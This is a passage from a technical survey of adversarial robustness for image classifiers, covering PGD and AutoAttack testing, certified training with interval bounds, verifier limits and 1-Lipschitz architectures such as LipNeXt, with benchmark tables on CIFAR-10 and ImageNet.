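Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, so in practice training approximates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball and moves every pixel by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. After each step, it sets any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 for each training image. They say this makes a training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

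PGD returns the loss at one point in the ball, and that loss cannot exceed the maximum over the ball. As Brau and colleagues point out, adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the worst-case loss can be large even when that bound is small.

A classifier with one input shows how PGD can miss an error. Suppose its margin is 1 − 4·max(0, x − 0.5), and the ball around x = 0 runs from −1 to 1. The ReLU unit is inactive at every x up to 0.5, so the slope there is 0, and PGD started at any of these points does not move and returns a margin of 1. At x = 1 the margin is −1 and the classifier is wrong. A random start lands above 0.5 one time in four, so a few restarts would expose the error. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and errors can occupy a tiny fraction of a ball with that many dimensions, so random restarts can miss them.

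Training against PGD can make this worse, because weights that prevent PGD from finding adversarial examples lower the training loss just as well as weights that eliminate those examples.

### Broken defences and standard tests

Many published defences turned out to have only made adversarial examples harder to find. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a number of recent defences had made gradients useless to an attacker without making the networks much more robust. Some of these defences passed the image through a step with no usable gradient, and gradient attacks worked again once the attackers replaced that step with a smooth approximation. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against attacks adapted to each defence. In 2025, defences meant to keep language models from obeying malicious instructions failed against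 attackers who adapted to them, after having resisted fixed collections of attacks.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, published in 2020, made it harder to report such results by accident. It runs four attacks that need no tuning, including improved versions of PGD and one that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The public leaderboard RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models under fixed limits. It excludes defences that merely disable gradients and invites outside researchers to try adapted attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to have overestimated a model's robustness.

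This makes models comparable, but the result is still an upper bound. Bartoldson and colleagues note that even PGD with 40 steps tends to give accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack, and a better attack than AutoAttack could lower the figures further.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 models that have AutoAttack accuracies of 27% to 64% at 8/255. These models classify 82% to 94% of unmodified images correctly, whereas the paper's ordinary reference model reaches 99.44%. Their accuracy is also substantially lower than that of ordinary networks with the same architecture.

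### How far scale takes tested robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional image network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training images came from generative models, in sets of 5 million to 100 million. Seven generator settings produced images of different quality, as measured by how closely their statistics matched those of real images. The team then fitted formulas to the results, of which the simplest has the form

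loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Both B and E depend on the quality of the images.

The fits showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, a network less than a third of its size scored 71.59%, about one point higher. The 73.71% network raised the best published result from 71.07%, using over 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 500 million training samples. It classified 93.68% of unmodified images correctly.

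The fits predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. The team put human performance at about the same level and estimated that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match it, which would take 25,000 of the graphics processors used in 2024 about 3,000 years. This estimate extrapolates nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run, so the exact figure deserves little trust. It is better evidence that this training recipe becomes impractical long before it reaches human performance.

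To find out why accuracy would level off below 100%, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other attacked images correctly, the three humans averaged 90.46% on the whole test set. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. Some of these no longer showed anything clearly. In about 280 of the invalid images (39%), the attack had produced a picture of a different class, which misled most of the humans in the same way as the network.

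Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. The three labellers were a small sample and, as members of the research team, had an interest in the result. The attacks also targeted the network, so the study does not measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them. It does show a problem with the radius. If a ball around a picture of a horse contains a convincing picture of a deer, a certificate for that ball guarantees that the classifier will call the deer a horse. A certified accuracy of 100% at 8/255 would therefore be undesirable on CIFAR-10, even if it were achievable.

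### Training for proof

Certified training replaces the attack with a bound from a relaxation. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), pushes the whole ball through the network with interval arithmetic and obtains a lower limit on the margin over each rival class. It then computes the loss as if all these lower limits occurred at once. The result is at least as large as the true worst-case loss, so for every image

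loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss.

In the earlier absolute-value example, the true minimum margin was 0.5 and the interval bound was −0.5. With two classes, the standard cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so the true worst-case loss is 0.47 and the IBP loss is 0.97. An attack finds the worst case if it reaches x = 1. To lower the IBP loss, training has to change the weights until the intervals become narrow, and a verifier can then use the same intervals as a proof.

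Training a network to have narrow intervals lowers its accuracy on unmodified images. In De Palma's comparison, the best network trained with IBP alone for a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 56.18%, but it classifies only 68.06% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 88.23% for an adversarially trained network in the same study.

More recent methods mix the two losses. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and others introduced in an earlier paper, minimises

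(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × IBP loss,

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is pure IBP. For any value in between, the mixture may lie above or below the true worst case, so it proves nothing by itself. The proof comes after training, from a branch-and-bound verifier. A related method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around the point that the attack found. Another, IBP-R, adds a penalty to adversarial training for each unstable unit, proportional to the area of the triangle that a relaxation would draw around it.

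The best value of α depends strongly on the radius. De Palma uses 0.5 for MTL-IBP at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. Even a weight that small has a strong effect in a deep network, because intervals widen from layer to layer and the IBP loss can be enormous. In the absolute-value example, the same weight would raise the loss only from 0.474 to 0.476. The mixture helps most at the smaller radius. In the strongest published runs that De Palma lists, MTL-IBP reaches a certified accuracy of 64.41% and a standard accuracy of 78.82% at 2/255, both well above pure IBP. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 35.41%, compared with 34.97% for IBP.

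### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with tighter bounds often gives worse networks than training with interval arithmetic, even though interval arithmetic is the loosest common relaxation. CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with CROWN's backward bounds, has a certified accuracy of 53.97% at 2/255 and 32.59% at 8/255, in both cases more than two points below IBP, which uses intervals alone.

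*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes two explanations for the gap. One, from Jovanović and colleagues, traces it to optimisation. A tighter bound can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes it a poor guide for gradient descent. This can happen in CROWN, where a common rule gives an unstable unit with input limits l and u a lower line of slope 1 if u > −l, and slope 0 otherwise. For ReLU(x − 0.01) + ReLU(−x − 0.01) on [−1, 1], both slopes are 0, so the lower bound on the sum is 0. If the first constant changes from −0.01 to 0.01, the first slope becomes 1 and the bound falls to −0.99, while the interval bound stays at 0.

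The other explanation, from Mao and colleagues, is that IBP training produces networks on which interval bounds are close to the exact ones, while training with other relaxations does not. If so, a bound's looseness on an ordinary network is a poor guide to its looseness on a network trained with that bound.

Melis and colleagues write that tighter relaxations consistently do worse, but De Palma's table contains exceptions. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the tighter CROWN-IBP reaches 22.14% at a radius of 1/255, while IBP reaches 19.82%. More recently, researchers have tried to smooth out jumps in the loss so that training can exploit tight bounds. The poor results from tighter relaxations therefore look like a difficulty with current optimisation methods, and there is no theorem that looser bounds must do better.

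### What verifiers can settle after certified training

Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 best shows how many cases verifiers leave undecided on such networks. Kaulen trained six convolutional classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The basic network, CNN-7, has seven layers, and a wider version has more units in each layer. Ladner and colleagues report the standard accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts. The last column is the sum of the certified accuracy and the timeouts, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

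| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
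| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

For CNN-7 at 8/255, the true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, so a better verifier could raise the certified figure for this network by at most 1.34 points.

More is unsettled at 2/255. The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the basic network's, but it may be the more robust of the two and simply harder to verify. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, which contains the basic network's whole range. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks alone amount to about 35 days of computing on one machine, so trying again with a much longer limit would take a lot of computing time.

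### Taking the gap apart

The gap between 73.71% and roughly 35% at 8/255 reflects differences in network size, training data, training method and verifier. De Palma's experiments help to separate them, because they run the same attack on two networks with the same CNN-7 architecture, one trained adversarially and the other with certified training.

| Network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Standard accuracy | Attack-tested accuracy | Certified accuracy |
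|---|---|---|---|
| Large WideResNet, adversarial training (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | not reported |
| CNN-7, adversarial training (De Palma) | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% of first 500 images |
| CNN-7, certified training (De Palma) | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |

Tested accuracy falls by 32 points between the first row and the second. The large network has far more parameters and trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, while De Palma's networks used CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Switching from adversarial to certified training on the same architecture lowers tested accuracy by another 5 points and standard accuracy by 23 points. Counting only images with a proof of robustness, rather than all those that survive attacks, lowers accuracy by a further 1.3 points.

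Very little of the gap therefore comes from the difference between tested and proved robustness on networks built for verification. Most of it comes from the higher tested robustness of other networks, which verifiers cannot handle (second row). De Palma gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to 600 seconds per image and obtained no proofs for the adversarially trained CNN-7 at 8/255. At 2/255, a similar network survived AutoAttack on 73.26% of the test images, but the verifier proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500. It did better on TinyImageNet at 1/255, with 17.4%. Melis and colleagues tried the first ten images on each of five adversarially trained networks, including two for MNIST digits, and proved none robust within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images per network would be weak evidence alone, but the result agrees with De Palma's larger sample.

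These are small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues tested their 73.71% network only with attacks, so its true robust accuracy is at most that figure, and no useful lower bound is known. The network has many more layers than CNN-7. Its units also compute the smooth function SiLU instead of ReLU, so fixing a unit as active or inactive would not make it linear. Given the results for CNN-7, a current verifier could probably prove almost nothing about this network's robustness at 8/255.

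Some evidence suggests that AutoAttack's estimates are close to true robust accuracy. On De Palma's certified network, proofs show that it overestimates true robust accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Li and colleagues describe small adversarially trained networks that complete verifiers have shown to be highly robust. Neither finding settles whether AutoAttack is accurate on large networks. Certified training favours networks that behave simply inside the ball, and these may be easier to attack thoroughly as well as to verify.

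Early attempts to give certified training the same scale have had mixed results. Kaulen's wider network gained half a point of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet but lost nearly a point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 40.39% in De Palma's comparison belongs to SortNet, whose design limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Extra synthetic images have raised SortNet's certified accuracy further, so at least one kind of provably robust network can benefit from more data.

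### How much certified accuracy varies between training runs

Many reported gains in certified accuracy are only a few points, so it matters how much retraining the same network changes the figure. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. The seed determines chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. All ten networks reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007. On average it proved 54.3% of the images robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

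In a second experiment, where the networks had to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves to check whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.966 at every radius. On the Mars pictures it fell as low as 0.311, so the network with the best certified score on one set of images may have a mediocre score on another.

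Le and Cao compare these spreads with the gains in 11 papers that gave no confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and they conclude that results in the field are "likely unconvincing". The comparison is too harsh on certified training. They trained their own networks in the ordinary way, which does nothing to make verification easy, and stopped the verifier after five minutes per image, so part of the spread may reflect how hard each network was to verify rather than how robust it was. They also chose radii at which robustness can be proved for some images but not others, and chance differences show most at such radii.

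De Palma repeated the main certified-training experiments six times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average certified accuracy were never wider than ±0.5 points. They would have been wider if seed variance were as large as Le and Cao found. Gains of several points in certified training are therefore credible, but a gain of a few tenths from a single run is not. De Palma also tuned the training settings directly on the images used for evaluation, as is common in the field, so the published accuracies probably slightly overestimate accuracy on new images.

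### Learning from a teacher that resists attacks

Two methods from 2026 try to combine the strengths of both kinds of training through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained network that nobody can verify. The student has the same architecture and also trains with interval bounds.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, pulls the student's values in the last hidden layer, both at an attacked image and across their intervals, towards the teacher's values at the original image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, standard accuracy rose by a point, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89% to 35.05%, was well within the noise.

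Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, instead uses the teacher's final answers. It trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and adds the IBP loss. One possible advantage is that the student has a finite target, whereas ordinary adversarial training rewards larger margins without limit. If the teacher assigns 80% to "horse" and 10% to "deer", the ideal margin between the two is ln 8, or about 2.1.

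Training the student on attacked images is essential. When Melis and colleagues trained a student without interval bounds to copy a robust teacher using only unmodified images, it classified 81.32% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0.52% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. A network can thus match a robust network's answers on unmodified images almost perfectly while its decision boundary lies in quite different places.

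AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 65.08% at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. Each figure is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than that of De Palma's first CC-Dist run in the same setting, which is too little to rank the two methods. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist in their own software with their own teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with the 64.60% De Palma had reported. This gap of almost five points is several times what either method gained from distillation at that radius. Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference between the two set-ups.

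## Guarantees from limiting how fast the output can change

Verifiers examine a finished network one input at a time, and they fail on most networks that resist attacks well. Another approach is to build the network so that its scores can change only slowly as the input changes. The margin at an input then gives a minimum distance from that input to the decision boundary, and computing the margin takes a single run of the network.

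The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. If F(x) is the list of all class scores, then ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every input x and every change δ. A function is 1-Lipschitz if this holds with L = 1.

### From margin to radius

Suppose a change δ moves the scores by a list of amounts v, whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂. For a given length of v, the margin over a rival falls most when the winning score drops by some amount a, the rival's score rises by a, and the other scores stay put. The length of v is then √(a² + a²) = a√2, and the margin falls by 2a, which is √2 times that length. The margin can therefore fall by at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The label cannot change before the margin reaches 0, so

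robust radius ≥ margin / (L√2).

A classifier with two labels can use a single score f(x) and report its sign. The bound is then |f(x)|/L, without the √2. For the linear score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, L is 5 and the bound at (3, 4) is 20/5 = 4, which is the exact distance to the boundary. For a curved or bent function, the bound is usually smaller than the true distance, because L is the steepest slope anywhere and the function may be less steep between x and the boundary.

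Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. One is 1-Lipschitz and has a margin of about 0.34, which gives a certified radius of 0.34/√2, about 0.24. The other, an ordinary residual network called ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, 30 times as large, but this margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. That is an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 146/√2, about 103.

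A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless L is known. Multiplying every score by 100 would multiply both the margin and L by 100 without changing any decision region.

### Why multiplying layer constants fails on ordinary networks

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, but training does not compute it. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L and takes little compute. For example, if one function stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU has constant 1, so the bound is the product of the linear layers' largest singular values.

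This bound is exact only if each layer and the next stretch the same direction most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave both coordinates unchanged. The true constant is 1, but the product of the layer constants is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the certificate would be about a million times too small.

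Orthogonal matrices avoid the mismatch. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so all its singular values are 1. A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a constant of exactly 1, equal to the product bound.

### Penalty, parameterisation and manifold optimisation

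Gradient descent does not by itself keep weight matrices orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by whether they change the loss, the network or the optimiser.

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which are trained with an added penalty, (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all entries. With the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. However, running more than a few such steps after each update would take too much compute, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. The layers end up only close to orthogonal, so L is not guaranteed to be 1.

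Parameterisation removes this uncertainty. The network learns an unrestricted matrix θ and applies a different matrix W, computed from θ by a formula whose result is always orthogonal. One such formula is the Cayley transform:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ.

The matrix A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), so the transpose of I − A is I + A. These two matrices commute, so each factor in the product WᵀW cancels with its inverse, leaving I. The inverse of I + A always exists because Av is perpendicular to v for every vector v, so v + Av can be zero only when v is zero.

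For a 2 × 2 example, let θ have 0.5 in its upper right corner and 0 elsewhere. Then A has 0.5 in the upper right corner and −0.5 in the lower left, and the formula gives a W with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). This is a rotation by about 53 degrees. It sends (3, 4) to (−1.4, 4.8), and both vectors have length 5. However gradient descent changes θ, W remains a rotation. After training, an engineer can compute W once and store it, so the layer takes no longer to run than an ordinary one.

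Convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position in an image, are harder to make orthogonal. In 2021, Trockman and Kolter extended the Cayley transform to convolutions using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the image's edges applies a separate matrix to each frequency, and the Cayley transform can make each of these matrices orthogonal. This requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training.

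Manifold optimisation learns W directly and changes the optimiser to keep W orthogonal. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it. Removing the part of the step that points away from the surface makes the step tangent, but a tangent step still leaves the surface because the surface curves. Suppose each update multiplies a 2 × 2 rotation by I + A, where A has 0.1 and −0.1 off the diagonal and zeros on it. Each update stretches every vector by a factor of √1.01, so after 1,000 updates vectors would be about 145 times too long. The optimiser therefore multiplies by the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is orthogonal whenever A is skew-symmetric. In this example, exp(A) is a rotation by 0.1 radians.

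### Losses that ask for a margin

A known L makes certificates valid, but Brau and colleagues warn that they can all be close to 0 if training ignores the margins. To certify an image at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin above 0.14 × √2 = 0.20. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

loss = max(0, L√2·ε − margin).

An image with a margin of 0.05 has a loss of 0.15, and one with a margin of 0.34 has no loss. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature, and applies the cross-entropy loss. A higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

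The abstaining classifier of Leino and colleagues provides another loss. It adds an extra class whose score is always L√2·ε above the runner-up's, so the network can certify an image only if the winning class beats the extra one. Ordinary training on the enlarged set of classes then rewards certified answers. A later version, EMMA, adapts the required margin to the closest rival class for each image.

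The choice of loss can matter more than the architecture. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports that the same 1-Lipschitz architecture reaches 93.2% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 with another. Prach and Lampert found no way to get both at once.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can compute

For large certificates, the score should rise as fast as the constraint allows, with slope 1 from the boundary to the input. Plain ReLU networks cannot do this and bend at the same time. For example, a network can compute the absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches lengths by √2, and the second adds the two outputs, which can stretch lengths by √2 again. Scaling both layers down to constant 1 leaves |x|/2. Only one of the two units is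 active at any x, so half the slope is lost, and certificates computed from this score would be half as large as they could be.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that the problem is general. A network that alternates weight matrices of Lipschitz constant at most 1 with activations that act on each unit separately and never decrease, such as ReLU, must be linear if its score has slope 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU layer preserves the full slope only where its units are active, and units that are active everywhere pass their input through unchanged.

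Their remedy, GroupSort, sorts the values within small groups of units. With groups of two, called MaxMin, each pair (a, b) becomes the larger value followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it doesn't reduce the slope. To compute |x|, the first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2. This gives |x| with its full slope, and every layer has constant 1. Anil and colleagues also proved that requiring orthogonal weights doesn't rule out any function that a network of this kind can compute with slope 1 almost everywhere, because each matrix in such a network can be replaced by one with all singular values equal to 1 without changing the function.

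They also showed that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function, although Brau and colleagues note that the proof uses ℓ∞ geometry and does not immediately extend to ℓ2.

ReLU turns out to be adequate in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

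x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. These layers are 1-Lipschitz for any W and b. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer turns the pair (1, 3) into (3, 1) and leaves (3, 1) as it is, so it computes MaxMin exactly. The theorem of Anil and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only networks without the added input. Every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, so layers that sort can build all those with slope at most 1. Such functions come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

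The result does not cover the classifiers used in practice, because it leaves the network's first linear map unrestricted and requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz. Practical networks limit that map as well. Murari and colleagues overcome this with a modified architecture that needs only d + 3 units per layer for d inputs. But both theorems concern a single output. Their extension to several outputs gives good approximations that may break the Lipschitz constraint, so the question remains open for classifiers with more than two classes.

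The evidence conflicts on whether limited capacity holds back certified accuracy in practice. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the best Lipschitz networks tended to underfit, and they raised certified accuracy by up to 8.5 points by adding orthogonal layers and training on generated images. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes over CIFAR-10 without altering the images. A fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, seven times the usual radius, but did much worse on test images. These networks evidently have enough capacity to fit 50,000 training images. The underfitting in other work may come from shorter training and altered images, and capacity could become the limit again with far more data.

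### LipNeXt

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had fewer than 100 million parameters and improved little when made larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to 2 billion parameters by combining manifold optimisation with a convolution-free architecture.

They dropped convolutions because of a theorem about kernels that act on one channel, that is, on one of the grids of numbers into which a network turns an image. Such a convolution, with wrapping at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Averaging neighbouring pixels, for example, would erase a pattern of alternating 1s and −1s. A kernel with a single 1 merely shifts the image, so LipNeXt uses shifts. Each block of the network works as follows:

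1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one position, in equal parts up, down, left and right.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply another orthogonal matrix and add a constant.
5. Replace the values in three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

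At the end, the network takes the ℓ2 length of each channel over all positions and passes these lengths to the classifier. Without the shifts, information cannot move between positions, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowers it, to 67.4%.

The optimiser saves time by using only the first three terms of the series for exp(A), which it can compute with matrix multiplications that run fast on graphics processors. These terms are almost exact when A is small, and large networks train with small steps. To stop the small errors from building up, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass over the data. The 2-billion-parameter network took 17.8 minutes per pass over ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, a 2025 Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters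 that uses Fourier transforms.

The CIFAR-10 results, all for ℓ2 radii, are:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images in training | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
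| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Making the network larger mostly improves standard accuracy. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters adds 4.5 points of standard accuracy, 2.5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255 and only 0.9 points at 108/255. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii. An older network, AOL, has higher certified accuracy than either at 108/255 (49.0%), but its standard accuracy is only 71.6%.

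On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two ℓ2 radii. LiResNet is an earlier Lipschitz network, from 2023.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images in training | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
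| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt is well ahead, though the network it beats is 40 times smaller. At radius 36/255, it beats the best earlier result by half a point, using a network 23 times the size of BRONet but trained without generated images. These figures don't show how much of the remaining gap a 2-billion-parameter network trained with generated images would close.

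These percentages are not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ results for certified training. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is 12 times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Spread evenly over the image, an ℓ2 change of 36/255 alters each value by only 0.65/255, less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. But the ℓ2 limit also allows a single value to change by 36/255, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other. LipNeXt's 81.7% and SortNet's 40.39% therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes, and LipNeXt's higher figure does not show that Lipschitz networks in ℓ2 have overtaken the others.

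### How much more data helps

Hu and colleagues also list seven earlier ways of building Lipschitz layers, all trained with generated images. Networks built in these ways reach certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. Adding generated images alone raised BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3%, so the data made several times as much difference as the choice of layer.

To measure the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets so that every network had the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points to certified accuracy at 36/255. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data. The rate is not constant on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, adding data makes almost no difference at first, when data is scarce, and on MNIST the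 gains shrink as accuracy nears 100%. More computation on the same data also helped, but much less.

In the same experiments, a fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one after long training. Convolutional networks have a clear advantage in ordinary image classification, so this result suggests that the usual built-in assumptions about images help little with certified robustness.

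### When the score is the distance

For most 1-Lipschitz networks, the certificate is smaller than the robust radius. The two are equal if the score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Such a classifier is called a signed distance classifier. For example, dividing the linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 by its Lipschitz constant, L = 5, gives a signed distance classifier.

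*The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a proof that the signed distance of any two-label classifier is 1-Lipschitz. If two inputs have the same label, their distances to the opposite region differ by at most the distance between the inputs. If their labels differ, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of the line. A 1-Lipschitz score can therefore describe any two-label decision regions exactly, so limiting L to 1 does not restrict which regions a classifier can have, only how far the score can rise inside them.

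A classifier whose score exactly equals the signed distance to its decision boundary can still be fragile, like the linear one for handwritten 3s and 7s. Computing this distance for an existing network is at least as hard as complete verification, so researchers have instead trained new networks whose scores approximate the distance to their own boundaries.

*Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) presents an architecture whose score has a slope of magnitude 1, as a signed distance to the boundary must. In the experiments, the network approximated a signed distance classifier and gave a certificate from a single run. However, a slope of magnitude 1 does not guarantee that the score equals the distance. The function 1 + |x| has such a slope everywhere except at x = 0, but it never reaches 0 and so has no boundary, although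 its value at x = 0 would suggest one at distance 1. The score is guaranteed to equal the signed distance only near the boundary, and only where the score is smooth.

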